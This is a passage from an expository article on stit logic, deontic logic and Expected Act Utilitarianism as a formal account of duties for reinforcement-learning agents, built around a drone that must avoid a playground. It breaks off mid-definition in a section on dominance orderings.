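# Stit Logic and Expected Act Utilitarianism: A Formal Account of Agency and Duty for Artificial Agents

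## Background: duties, rewards and agents that act under chance

Stit logic is a formal logic of agency. "Stit" abbreviates "sees to it that", and the logic's central statements concern what an agent's choice guarantees, regardless of chance and what other agents do. The philosopher John Horty used it to build a theory of duty in which an agent ought to bring about whatever all its best actions guarantee. Horty's theory does not use probabilities, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022). Their logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), ranks actions by expected value, the probability-weighted average of the values of an action's possible outcomes. "Utilitarianism" here refers only to the use of numerical values, and the logic is compatible with many ethical theories.

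Engineers train many artificial agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They can tell little from a table of rewards about which duties the trained agent has or whether it fulfils them, and this practical problem motivates the paper.

### A drone with a mission and a duty

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) describes a drone that must carry biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. The city is a grid of cells, some of them closed, with a start, a checkpoint, a playground and the hospital. In every cell the drone can choose to move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 70%; otherwise the drone slips in one of the other three directions. If it moves into a wall or a closed cell, it stays where it was. The reward is +10 at the hospital and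 -1 in every other cell. The -1 represents operating costs and a penalty for not yet being at the goal. Once the drone reaches the hospital, it stays there.

A drone that maximises this reward takes the shortest route, which crosses a children's playground. An accidental leak would be especially bad there, but nothing in the rewards distinguishes the playground from any other cell. The designer could add a penalty there, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prefer to leave the reward unchanged and give the drone an explicit duty to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. The duty has to be probabilistic because the drone can slip, so it may be unable to guarantee that it avoids the playground.

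### Will, can, sees to it, ought

A duty of this kind is not a forecast of the drone's behaviour, and it is not a necessity either. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, bring out the difference with four sentences about a self-driving car:

- *The car will eventually change lanes.* This concerns what happens. A slippery patch might do all the work, and nothing follows about whether the car should change lanes.
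- *The car can change lanes.* This concerns ability, which the car may never use.
- *The car sees to it that it changes lanes.* This concerns agency: the car ensures the change.
- *The car ought to change lanes.* This concerns obligation, and the car may fail to meet it.

No two of these are equivalent. If a run of lucky slips carries the drone to the hospital, it gets there without having seen to it. If it flies over the playground, it does something it can do but ought not to do. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) contains an earlier version of the list, which classifies the "will" sentence as possibility, while the 2021 version classifies it as necessity. Each label has some justification, since "eventually" means "at some future moment", while "it will" excludes every future in which the thing doesn't happen. Neither reading involves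 agency or duty.

Engineers who verify software already have well-developed logics of necessity, but they cannot use □*p*, "necessarily *p*", to express "the drone ought to avoid the playground", because necessity implies truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists "if □*p* then *p*" among the standard assumptions about necessity. If □ meant "ought", this principle would become "if *p* is obligatory, then *p* is true", and no duty could be violated. A drone over the playground would therefore have no duty to avoid it.

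Designers also need to know what an agent should do *after* it has broken a duty. For example, a drone might have to leave the playground by the nearest edge, or land and alert an operator. Under the □ reading, "*p* is obligatory and *p* is false" is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies everything. So "if the drone has broken its duty, then *q*" is true for every *q*, including "it circles the playground until its battery runs out".

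Ernst Mally's logic of 1926, the first formal system of this sort, had this defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Mally reluctantly accepted "if obligatory, then true" because it seemed to follow from premises with no visible fault. Karl Menger later showed that in Mally's system a thing ought to be the case if and only if it *is* the case, which makes "ought" redundant.

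Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, began in earnest with a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, describe it as starting out as a special case of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Standard deontic logic, the system that grew out of it, writes O*p* for "it ought to be that *p*" and defines "*p* is permitted" as ¬O¬*p* and "*p* is forbidden" as O¬*p*. It keeps two principles from the logic of necessity: logical truths are obligatory, and if O(*p* → *q*) and O*p* both hold, then so does O*q*. It replaces "if O*p* then *p*" with the weaker "if O*p* then ¬O¬*p*", so that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. In terms of possible worlds, O*p* is true when *p* holds in every acceptable world, and there is always at least one acceptable world. The actual world need not be acceptable, so an agent can have a duty and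 break it.

Standard deontic logic has well-known puzzles. In Ross's paradox, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, because in any world where someone mails the letter, someone mails it or burns it. A more important gap for the drone is that "It ought to be that the material is at the hospital" specifies no agent, action or probability. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas made a similar complaint in 2022 about deontic logics generally. They noted that many either lack a model of the agent whose behaviour could be used to evaluate the formulas or leave out chance.

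### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent that acts under chance is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use, an MDP has these parts:

- a finite set S of states, one of them initial;
- a finite set A of actions, with A(s) the actions available in state s;
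- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance of reaching s′ when the agent takes action a in s;
- a reward R(s), which the agent receives on entering s;
- labels that record which basic propositions, such as "playground", are true in each state.

"Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. For the drone, the states are the cells of the grid. Conventions vary a little; in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), rewards depend on the whole transition from s to s′, and an agent may choose its action at random.

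A policy π is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. With every choice fixed, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes the Markov chain induced by the policy, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities P(s, s′) = T(s, π(s), s′) of moving from one to the next. Makarova and Abbas also use the term "controlled MDPs" for MDPs whose choices a policy has fixed.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole run. The standard choice is the discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state s under π is the expected value of that sum for a run that starts in s:

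V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

If the drone receives +10 for every step it spends at the hospital and the discount factor γ is 0.9, staying there is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. Without discounting, the sum would be infinite for any drone that reached the hospital, however long it took to get there. A discount factor of 1 makes sense when runs end, and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), where learning proceeds in finite episodes, allows it.

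A policy is optimal if no other policy gives any state a higher value. Richard Bellman's optimality equation characterises the optimal values V∗ by looking one step ahead:

V∗(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a in A(s) of Σ T(s, a, s′) V∗(s′), summing over next states s′.

An action that attains the maximum is Bellman-optimal in s. The value iteration algorithm finds the solution by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Discounting makes the values converge.

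In a simplified example with γ = 0.9, the drone hovers at a corner in a small part of a city. The playground is straight ahead, one move from the hospital. A street is to one side, and its first cell is two moves from the hospital. The other two sides of the corner are walls. The drone has two actions, *ahead* and *around*. Each succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Slips happen only at the corner in this example, to keep the arithmetic short.

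The hospital is worth 100, so the playground is worth -1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. The second street cell is worth 89 as well, and the first is worth -1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1. A drone that always chooses *ahead* at the corner reaches the playground with probability 0.7 and the street with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.2 it bumps into a wall and stays put. The corner's value V therefore satisfies

V = -1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 89 + 0.1 × 79.1 + 0.2 × V),

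which gives V ≈ 75.8. For *around* the two weights change places and V ≈ 69.3. *Ahead* is Bellman-optimal, and the reward-maximising drone heads for the playground.

The two actions tie at an extra playground penalty of 89 - 79.1 = 9.9, where the playground is worth the same as the first street cell. With a penalty of 9 the drone still chooses *ahead*, and with 10 it goes around. If the street were one cell longer, the tipping point would rise to about 18.8, and a penalty of 10 would no longer keep the drone away from the playground, although nothing about the children had changed. This illustrates on a small scale Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's worry that tuning rewards risks becoming more arbitrary as moral conflicts multiply.

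Somebody also has to choose a probability threshold. Makarova and Abbas concede that a bound of 0.5 can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive such figures from the failure rates of components and a wider safety case. That seems a fair reply for hardware. It is less obvious where the figure for a playground should come from, although a threshold of "at least 0.75" does mean the same thing on every map.

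### Stating what happens, and how probably

To state such bounds exactly, EAU borrows a language from computer science, Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL). Three sentences about the drone show most of what it can do:

- P≥0.9(F hospital): with probability at least 0.9, the drone *eventually* reaches the hospital.
- P≥0.75(G ¬playground): with probability at least 0.75, the drone is *always* outside the playground.
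- P≥0.75(¬playground U hospital): with probability at least 0.75, the drone stays out of the playground *until* it reaches the hospital.

The expressions inside the brackets are path formulas, which are true or false of a single run. "φ U ψ" ("φ until ψ") holds on a run if ψ is true at some point and φ is true at every point before it. The other two operators are defined using U, with F φ short for "true U φ" and G φ short for ¬F¬φ ("never not φ"). The operator X means "at the next step", and another version of U requires ψ to be true within n steps. Putting P and a probability bound in front of a path formula produces a state formula, which is true or false of a state in a Markov chain. State formulas can be combined with "and" and "not", and can occur inside path formulas.

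The difference between "always" and "until" matters to a hospital because only the "until" sentence requires the drone to arrive. A drone that hovers forever in a side street is certain to satisfy "always outside the playground" but has no chance of satisfying the "until" sentence.

In the toy city, both policies reach the hospital with certainty. Let x be the probability that a drone at the corner ever enters the playground. Under *ahead*, x = 0.7 + 0.2x, so x = 0.875. Under *around*, x = 0.1 + 0.2x, so x = 0.125. The drone therefore stays out of the playground with probability 0.125 under *ahead* and 0.875 under *around*. Only *around* meets the bound of 0.75, but its value is about 6.5 lower. Without a fixed policy, the probability has a minimum and a maximum over policies but no single value. In their 2022 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read a bound on an MDP without a fixed policy as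 a claim about every policy. On that reading, P≥0.75(G ¬playground) is false at the corner, even though *around* satisfies it.

All of these PCTL formulas describe how an agent behaves, not how it ought to behave. The drone over the playground makes P≥0.75(G ¬playground) false, but PCTL cannot express that the drone ought to have made it true. EAU can express this by placing PCTL formulas inside two further operators, one for what an agent sees to and one for what it ought to see to.

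### Where the account comes from

The agency operator predates its use in engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* credits Brian Chellas with the first clearly semantic account of action. It dates that work to 1969, while Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite it as 1968. *Stit and the language of agency* (Perloff, 1991) recounts that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the "stit" sentence form in 1988. They treated "sees to it that" as a modal operator, which takes a sentence and returns a sentence. Chellas later examined their theories against his own early proposal in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*. Horty tied agency to obligation in a 1996 article and then in the book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). The book is the source of Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU), which compares actions without using probabilities. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied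 DAU to Intel's proposed safety rules for self-driving cars in 2020 and extended that analysis in 2021. They replaced dominance with expected value in 2022, and in 2024 moved from duties based on a single action to duties based on a whole policy. In 2025 Makarova and Abbas developed an algorithm that searches for a high-reward policy among those that satisfy a given PCTL formula.

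## Seeing to it that something is so

### A tree of moments

A stit model starts with a tree of moments. Roughly, a moment is a possible slice of the world, as McNamara explains in *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, a review of Horty's book. The tree branches only towards the future, so a moment can have many possible futures but only one past. A history is a complete branch of the tree.

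Take the drone at the corner again, with its two slippery moves, *ahead* and *around*, and give it a third action, *land*, which always works. Let m be the moment at which it chooses. To keep the tree small, ignore everything after the next step. Seven histories then pass through m:

| History | The drone's choice | Where it is next |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | *ahead* | playground |
| h2 | *ahead* | street |
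| h3 | *ahead* | still at the corner |
| h4 | *around* | street |
| h5 | *around* | playground |
| h6 | *around* | still at the corner |
| h7 | *land* | on the ground at the corner |

"The drone will be in the playground at the next moment" is neither true nor false at m, because it is true on some histories through m and false on others. Stit logic therefore evaluates sentences at an index m/h, a moment paired with a history through it. The sentence is true at m/h1 and m/h5 and false at the other five indices.

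Two operators quantify over the histories through a moment m. Historical necessity, □A, is true at m/h if A is true on every history through m, in which case A is settled. Historical possibility, ◇A, is true at m/h if A is true on at least one history through m. At m, it is settled that the drone has reached the corner, and possible but not settled that the street comes next.

### Choices divide the histories

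The actions available to an agent at m, also called action tokens, partition the histories through m, so each history belongs to exactly one action. The drone has three actions at m: {h1, h2, h3}, {h4, h5, h6} and {h7}. If it chooses *ahead*, it rules out four histories, and chance determines which of the remaining three occurs.

An action here is nothing more than the set of histories it leaves open. Belnap and Perloff, in *In the realm of agents*, describe stit theory as avoiding any treatment of actions as things in their own right, and they also keep reference to intention to a minimum. The word "ahead" is a label for the reader's benefit. (Labels that recur from moment to moment are action types, which become important when an agent doesn't know which moment it is at.)

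The partitions must satisfy two constraints. One is *no choice between undivided histories*. If two histories still share a moment after m, they belong to the same action at m. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas draw a tree in which six histories pass through m and four of them stay together until a later moment m′. Those four must belong to the same action at m, and the agent cannot separate them until m′, where it has three actions. For the drone, this means that "in the playground after *ahead*" and "in the playground after *around*" are different moments, even though the drone is in the same grid cell. A single state of an MDP can therefore correspond to many moments of the tree.

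The other constraint, *independence of agents*, applies when several agents choose at the same moment. For every combination of one action per agent, at least one history must belong to all the actions in it. For two agents α and β, this means K ∩ L ≠ ∅ for every action K of α and every action L of β. If α's actions are the columns of a grid and β's are the rows, every cell must contain at least one history. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, call independence of agents the signature thesis of stit theory.

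Makarova and Abbas print the condition as Choice^m_α ∩ Choice^m_β ≠ ∅, where Choice^m_α is the set of α's actions at m. Taken literally, this requires the two agents to share an action, which conflicts with independence whenever either agent has more than one. Suppose both agents have action K and α also has another action K′. K and K′ are different parts of one partition, so they don't overlap, and no history combines α's K′ with β's K. The misprint doesn't affect their paper, which has a single agent and treats everyone else as part of the environment, but it would matter in a model of traffic with several agents.

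Even in its correct form, independence is a strong assumption. Two cars cannot both take the last parking space, so "take the space" cannot be an action available to both drivers. The modeller has to describe the choices as "head for the space" and leave open who gets it. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, say that the assumption can express freedom of choice, which they distinguish from freedom of will and freedom of action. The parking example fits this, since each driver is free to head for the space whatever the other does, but neither is sure of getting it.

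### Two ways of seeing to it

Write H_m for the set of histories through m, |A|_m for the histories in H_m on which A is true, and Choice^m_α(h) for the action of α that contains h. The Chellas stit operator, cstit, has this truth condition:

m/h ⊨ [α cstit: A] if and only if Choice^m_α(h) ⊆ |A|_m.

In words, the action that α takes on h leaves open only histories on which A is true. Such an action *guarantees* A.

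Let A be "at the next moment the drone is outside the playground". A is true on h2, h3, h4, h6 and h7. At m/h7 the drone has chosen to land, and its action {h7} lies inside that set, so the drone sees to it that A. At m/h4 the drone also stays out of the playground, but it does not see to it that A, because its action also contains h5, where A is false.

The deliberative stit, dstit, adds a negative condition:

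m/h ⊨ [α dstit: A] if and only if Choice^m_α(h) ⊆ |A|_m and |A|_m ≠ H_m.

The second clause means that A could have turned out false. Belnap and Perloff credit the idea to Franz von Kutschera and Horty, who arrived at it independently. Horty and Belnap (1995) compare it with other stit operators in *The deliberative stit*. Each operator can be defined in terms of the other, since [α dstit: A] is equivalent to [α cstit: A] ∧ ¬□A, and [α cstit: A] is equivalent to [α dstit: A] ∨ □A.

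Five principles show how cstit behaves:

- [α cstit: A] → A. What an agent sees to is true.
- [α cstit: A ∧ B] ↔ [α cstit: A] ∧ [α cstit: B]. Guaranteeing a conjunction is the same as guaranteeing both halves.
- ¬[α cstit: A] → [α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]]. All histories in an action agree about what the action guarantees, so an agent that does not ensure A also ensures that it does not.
- □A → [α cstit: A]. An agent sees to everything that is settled.
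- ◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇[β cstit: B] → ◇([α cstit: A] ∧ [β cstit: B]), where α and β are different agents. This is independence again: if each can ensure something separately, they can do so together.

Like □, cstit obeys the modal logic S5, in which an operator means "true at every point equivalent to this one". For cstit, two indices are equivalent when they are at the same moment and the agent takes the same action at both.

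Independence implies that if α can ensure A, no other agent can ensure ¬A at the same moment, since A and ¬A would then both hold on some history. It also implies that α cannot see to it that β sees to anything still open at that moment. Suppose α's action guarantees that β sees to it that A. That action overlaps every action of β, so every action of β must guarantee A, which means A was settled before anyone chose.

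### What an agent is able to do

The two kinds of operator can be combined to express ability. An agent α is able to see to it that A if ◇[α cstit: A] is true, meaning that at least one of its available actions guarantees A. At m, the drone is able to stay out of the playground at the next step because it can land. This is true even on h1, where it has chosen *ahead* and is about to enter the playground.

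Rong and Ding use the same form for legal power. If a seller has offered a buyer a phone at a stated price, the buyer has the power to bring it about that, at the next moment, the buyer owes the money and the seller owes the phone. The buyer has this power whether or not they accept the offer.

Ability requires more than possibility. The drone might be in the street at the next moment, but it is not able to see to it that it is there, because each action that might take it there might also take it somewhere else. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made a related point in the 1970s with a pack of cards. Someone picking a card from a face-down pack can ensure that the card is red or black, but they cannot ensure either colour in particular.

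Kenny concluded that the "can" of ability is not the possibility operator of modal logic, for which ◇(A ∨ B) always implies ◇A ∨ ◇B. Under the stit definition, this implication fails for ability, as it should. Let *pick* be the action {h_red, h_black} and let *decline* be {h_none}. *Pick* guarantees "red or black" without guaranteeing either colour, and *decline* guarantees neither colour. So ◇[α cstit: red ∨ black] is true while ◇[α cstit: red] and ◇[α cstit: black] are both false. The ◇ in the formula is still an ordinary possibility operator. The inference fails because of cstit, since an action can guarantee a disjunction without guaranteeing either half.

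### Necessary truths, a prisoner and a gust of wind

McNamara doubts that either operator captures agency. On the cstit definition, every agent sees to every necessary truth. The drone sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4 and, if it rained last Tuesday, it sees to that too. The deliberative stit removes these cases, but its logic is less convenient. An agent may deliberatively see to it that A without deliberatively seeing to it that A ∨ ¬A, even though A entails A ∨ ¬A. Since each operator can define the other, Horty works mainly with cstit, and EAU does the same. This choice is reasonable, provided that nobody reads a cstit sentence as a claim that the agent made a difference.

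The deliberative stit faces a harder problem with John Locke's prisoner. A man wakes in a room with someone he is glad to see and stays there willingly, not knowing that the door is locked. He stays on every history, so the deliberative stit implies that he does not see to it that he stays, even though he has considered leaving and decided against it. McNamara grants that a person who deliberates may have to *believe* there is an alternative, but finds it very contentious that there must be one. If an alternative must exist, agency requires an open future, and compatibilism, the view that free agency can exist in a deterministic world, is false by definition. Going back to cstit doesn't help much, because it implies that the man sees to it that he stays even if he sleeps through the whole visit.

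McNamara's gust of wind example applies to both operators. A gunman aims, fires and hits the victim, though a gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course. The action of firing therefore contains at least one history on which the bullet misses. Because firing doesn't guarantee the hit, the gunman did not see to it that the victim was hit. "This smacks of getting away with murder", McNamara writes. Cooperation raises a similar difficulty. Fred cannot see to it that he and Ginger dance together, because Ginger could refuse, yet it seems he might bring it about simply by asking.

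The drone often slips, so events like the gust of wind are common for it. If it chooses *ahead* and flies straight into the playground, it has not seen to it, in the cstit sense, that it entered the playground, because it might have slipped into the street. An accident investigator who relied on cstit alone would therefore have no grounds for holding the drone responsible.

One reply is to stop reading "sees to it" as "causes". *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot 2021) lists "causes" and "is responsible for" as common informal readings of stit sentences. An example that Sergot takes from a 1925 law review article by J. A. McLaughlin shows why these readings are risky. One person replaces the water in a traveller's keg with poison, a second pricks the keg so that it empties, and the traveller sets out and dies. Suppose the traveller could have stayed at home and lived, and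 that setting out with an empty keg meant certain death. Then neither the poisoner nor the person who pricked the keg guaranteed the death. The traveller guaranteed it by setting out and had an alternative, so only the traveller deliberatively saw to it. Cstit and dstit measure control over an outcome at a single moment, but blame often depends on something else.

Another reply is that the gunman, who cannot guarantee a hit, may well guarantee that a hit is highly probable. EAU adopts this reply by allowing probability bounds inside cstit.

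### Acting with a chance of success

In *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (2011), Jan Broersen puts the probability into the agency operator itself. Broersen criticizes stit theory for assuming that choices always succeed. For instance, a person may try to open a door without knowing that someone on the other side is holding it shut. The new operator, [α xstit≥c]A, means that α makes a choice that, by α's own beliefs, has a chance of at least c of making A true at the next moment.

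The agent attaches probabilities to the simultaneous choices of the other agents, one of which may be "nature", and it is certain of its own choice. Because agents choose independently, the probability of a combination of choices is the product of their separate probabilities. A choice's chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that lead to A.

*A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* (Broersen, 2014) gives a numerical example with two agents. The first believes that the second will take its three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One of the first agent's choices makes A true if the second takes either of the last two options, so its chance of success is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Another makes A true only if the second takes the middle option, so its chance is 0.3. If the second agent takes its first option, the first agent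 can have seen to it that A with a chance of at least 0.4 even though A is false.

When c = 1, the operator reduces to the ordinary one for guaranteeing something at the next moment. When c is below 1, an agent can see to something that turns out to be false. If an agent sees to A and to B with a chance of at least 0.9 each, the chance of both is only guaranteed to be at least 0.8, because A and B may fail in different tenths of the cases. In general, if the separate chances are at least c and k, the chance of both is at least c + k − 1.

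Broersen also defines an *attempt*. An agent attempts A if its choice is at least as likely to bring about A as any other available choice, and more likely than at least one of them. Buying a lottery ticket is an attempt to win the jackpot, even though the chance is tiny, because there is no chance of winning without a ticket.

Suppose the gunman thinks there is a 1% chance of the gust and is otherwise sure of his aim. By firing, he sees to the hit with a 99% chance, and he also attempts it, since not firing has no chance of success. Both statements are true whether or not the wind blows. Broersen welcomes this result. He argues that a drunk driver who is stopped by the police and one who kills a pedestrian have done the same moral wrong because they took the same risk, and that the difference between a fine and a manslaughter conviction is a legal one.

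This accounts for the attempt, but McNamara's complaint was that the gunman *hit* somebody. Adding "and the victim was hit" to the attempt would still leave out something about how the hit came about, since the combination would also be true if the gunman missed and a stray bullet from elsewhere struck the victim at the same moment.

The definition of attempt is also stricter than the everyday notion. At the corner, the chance of being outside the playground at the next step is 0.3 for *ahead*, 0.9 for *around* and 1 for *land*. A drone that goes around does not attempt to avoid the playground, because landing would have given it a better chance of doing so. If *land* were not an option, going around would be an attempt. Similarly, someone who buys one lottery ticket when they could have bought two is not attempting to win.

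Broersen's probabilities are degrees of belief, and Broersen (2013), in *Probabilistic stit logic and its decomposition*, separates the logic into a part about choice and a purely epistemic part. In an MDP, by contrast, the probabilities are facts about the model, and a drone can act on them without believing anything. Streit, in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, uses a simpler probabilistic stit logic to argue that two rival stit accounts of responsibility only appear to conflict, because they rest on different background assumptions.

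### Open alternatives in deterministic software

Stit theory assumes that the future is open. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) places the theory's notion of agency within an indeterministic worldview, in which agents help to narrow down how things may go. A deployed drone fits this view poorly because its policy already determines what it will choose in every state.

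If the tree contained only what such a drone might really do, it would still branch, because the drone can slip, but the drone would have just one action at every moment, the whole of H_m. Then [α cstit: A] would be equivalent to □A. Since A cannot be true on all of H_m and false on part of it, [α dstit: A] would be false for every A, and the drone would always be in the position of Locke's prisoner.

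EAU avoids this by building its tree from the MDP before anyone fixes a policy. Every action available in an MDP state is also available at the corresponding moments in the tree. The drone "can" land in the sense that it would land if its software output *land*.

Philosophers have long debated whether people can do otherwise just because they would succeed if they tried. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) thinks this is not enough. Someone whose obsession is so deep that they could never try anything else might still succeed if they tried, but we would not say that they can do otherwise. List defends compatibilism differently. The complete physical state of the world may allow only one future, but a coarser description of an agent and its surroundings can fit several, so several actions can be possible *for the agent*.

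This helps only partly in the drone's case. If the coarse description covers the drone's position and the map, all its moves remain possible. If it also covers the policy, only one move does, and a policy seems to belong to an agent's state at least as much as an obsession does. Randomising the policy would open up real alternatives, but it would also make the choice a matter of luck. Kokko's *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will* raises a similar objection to List, who locates indeterminism at the psychological level.

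Broersen's 2014 chapter mentions another compatibilist option, that an agent may treat each of its choices as open because it cannot know which one is determined. This suits a deliberating person better than a controller that has no beliefs about itself. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (Sekatskaya, 2024) formulates the traditional requirement so that the alternatives may be open shortly *before* the action. For the drone, the last such moment may have been during training, when its engineers could still have given it a different policy.

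The engineers' point of view seems the best one for EAU. Before deployment they really can choose what the drone will do at the corner, and they need to know what each option would guarantee. The "if" is enough for this, and nobody has to decide whether the drone has free will. But a claim about what the drone can do is then only as accurate as the model's list of options and outcomes. If the designer leaves out *land*, the drone in the model can no longer ensure that it stays out of the playground, although the real drone's motors could still set it down. The designer can also give the drone an ability in the model that it doesn't have in reality, by leaving out the slips.

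## From the value of outcomes to what an agent ought to do

Horty adds a function, Value, to the tree of moments because knowing what each action guarantees is not enough to determine which action the drone ought to take. Value assigns a real number to every history. A history has the same number at every moment along it, and any two histories can be compared. The theory uses only the order of the numbers, so a history with value 10 is better than one with value 5, but not twice as good.

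Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, reads the numbers as legal or moral evaluations rather than the agent's private preferences, so an agent can have a duty it would rather not have. But each history has the same number for every agent. Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book of the same title, objects that this rules out Prisoner's Dilemmas. Suppose two people each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other person gets 0. If a history's value is the sum of what the two people get, mutual cooperation is worth 6, mutual defection is worth 2, and either outcome with a lone defector is worth 5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other person does, so there is no dilemma. Bartha would let values vary from agent to agent.

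### What ought to be

Horty starts with an ought that mentions no agent. "It ought to be that A", written OA, is true at m/h if A is true on all the histories through m that have the highest value. (If there are infinitely many histories, there may be no best one, and the definition needs a small adjustment.) The operator satisfies the principles of standard deontic logic, and also □A → OA (whatever is settled ought to be) and OA → ◇A (whatever ought to be is still possible).

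An agent who fails to do what it ought to do can acquire a new obligation, even though the values of histories stay fixed, because fewer histories remain open as time passes. In *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes from the Ruhr University Bochum, Anne ought to fly to see her aunt, and ought to call if she doesn't go. She flies in the best history through the first moment. Once she has failed to go, the visit is no longer possible, and she ought to call because she does so in the best remaining history.

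McNamara doubts the principle that whatever ought to be is still possible. It is now settled that some children will die of starvation, yet that ought not to be so. So O expresses what is best among the futures still open, which is a narrower notion than what would be ideal. The narrower notion is probably the right one for a theory of duty, since nobody can bring about a future that is already closed.

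### The Meinong-Chisholm thesis

The simplest way to derive what an agent ought to do from what ought to be is to equate the two. According to the Meinong-Chisholm thesis, named after the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, an agent α ought to see to it that A if and only if it ought to be that α sees to it that A. This duty is written O[α cstit: A].

The agency operator helps address some old difficulties with the thesis. "Albert ought to win the medal" can mean that Albert deserves it after so much training, or that he had better win it for the team. The first reading is written O(win), and the second O[Albert cstit: win]. If Albert can do his best but cannot guarantee a win, O(win) can be true while O[Albert cstit: win] is false.

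Peter Geach raised a different objection, based on the fact that, necessarily, Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred. The thesis therefore seems to imply that Fred ought to dance with Ginger exactly when Ginger ought to dance with Fred. Horty replies that "Fred sees to it that they dance" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance" are different propositions, even though the outcome is the same, so one can be obligatory without the other. McNamara finds the model behind this reply odd because neither partner can refuse. This follows from the independence of agents, since if Fred can ensure that they dance, Ginger cannot ensure that they don't.

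### The gambling problem

Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, rejects the thesis for another reason. In his example, an agent has $5 and can bet it on a coin toss, and dollars are the only thing of value.

| History | The agent's choice | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | gamble | wins | 10 |
| g2 | gamble | loses | 0 |
| g3 | keep the $5 | no bet | 5 |

The best history is g1. On g1 the agent gambles, and its action guarantees that it gambles, so O[α cstit: gamble] is true. By the Meinong-Chisholm thesis, the agent ought to gamble. This seems plainly wrong, since the agent can't make itself win and may end up with nothing. The conclusion doesn't depend on the odds or the size of the loss. It would still follow if the coin landed the right way only once in a million tosses, and it still follows in the *Session 10* version, where losing has a value of -20.

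Bartha points out that the example depends on ignoring the bookmaker, who loses what the gambler wins. If the bookmaker's money counts equally, all three histories have the same total, so all are best and the thesis yields no duty to gamble. Bartha suggests replacing the bet with research that might bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster, with consequences for everyone. In the best history, the authorities allow the research and it goes well, so the thesis implies that they ought to allow it, however likely the disaster is.

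The problem can arise without chance. In an example of Bentzen's, two friends who cannot communicate each decide whether to go into town. The outcome is worth 3 if both go, 2 if both stay at home, and 1 if only one goes. In the best history, both go, so under the thesis each has a duty to go, even though the other may stay at home.

McNamara's subtler worry concerns a principle in Horty's semantics that if something ought to be, then so ought anything it necessitates. Winning necessitates gambling, so if it ought to be that the agent wins, it ought to be that the agent gambles. Philosophers have questioned this principle because of puzzles such as Ross's paradox about the letter. If it fails for "ought to be", the thesis may survive the gambling problem. So the example refutes only the combination of the thesis and the best-histories account of what ought to be. That is still enough for Horty's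 purpose, because his agents' duties have to come from the values of histories, and the combination leads to bad advice.

### Ranking actions by dominance

The friends and the gambler can choose actions but not histories, so Horty ranks actions. The simplest ranking compares them as sets of histories. For two sets X and Y,

X ≤ Y if and only if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in X and every h′ in Y.

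Y is at least as good as X when even the worst history in Y is at least as good as the best in X. Gambling has the values {10, 0} and keeping the money has {5}, so neither set is at least as good as the other, and the unwanted duty no longer follows.

This ranking is too cautious when other agents are involved. In another example from *Session 10*, a student decides whether to study or slack while an administrator independently decides whether the examiner will be tough or easy. The following values illustrate the problem:

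| | Tough examiner | Easy examiner |
|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 4 | 8 |
| **Slack** | 1 | 6 |

Slacking with an easy examiner (6) is better than studying with a tough one (4), so the two sets are incomparable. But studying beats slacking by 3 with the tough examiner and by 2 with the easy one, so the student can see that studying is better without knowing who the examiner will be. This is sure-thing reasoning, which the statistician Leonard Savage made into a principle of decision theory.

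To build it into the ranking, let State^m_α be the set of joint choices open at m to all the agents other than α. For actions K and K′ of α:

- K′ *weakly dominates* K, written K ⪯ K′, if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every S in State^m_α.
- K′ *strongly dominates* K, written K ≺ K′, if K ⪯ K′ but not K′ ⪯ K.

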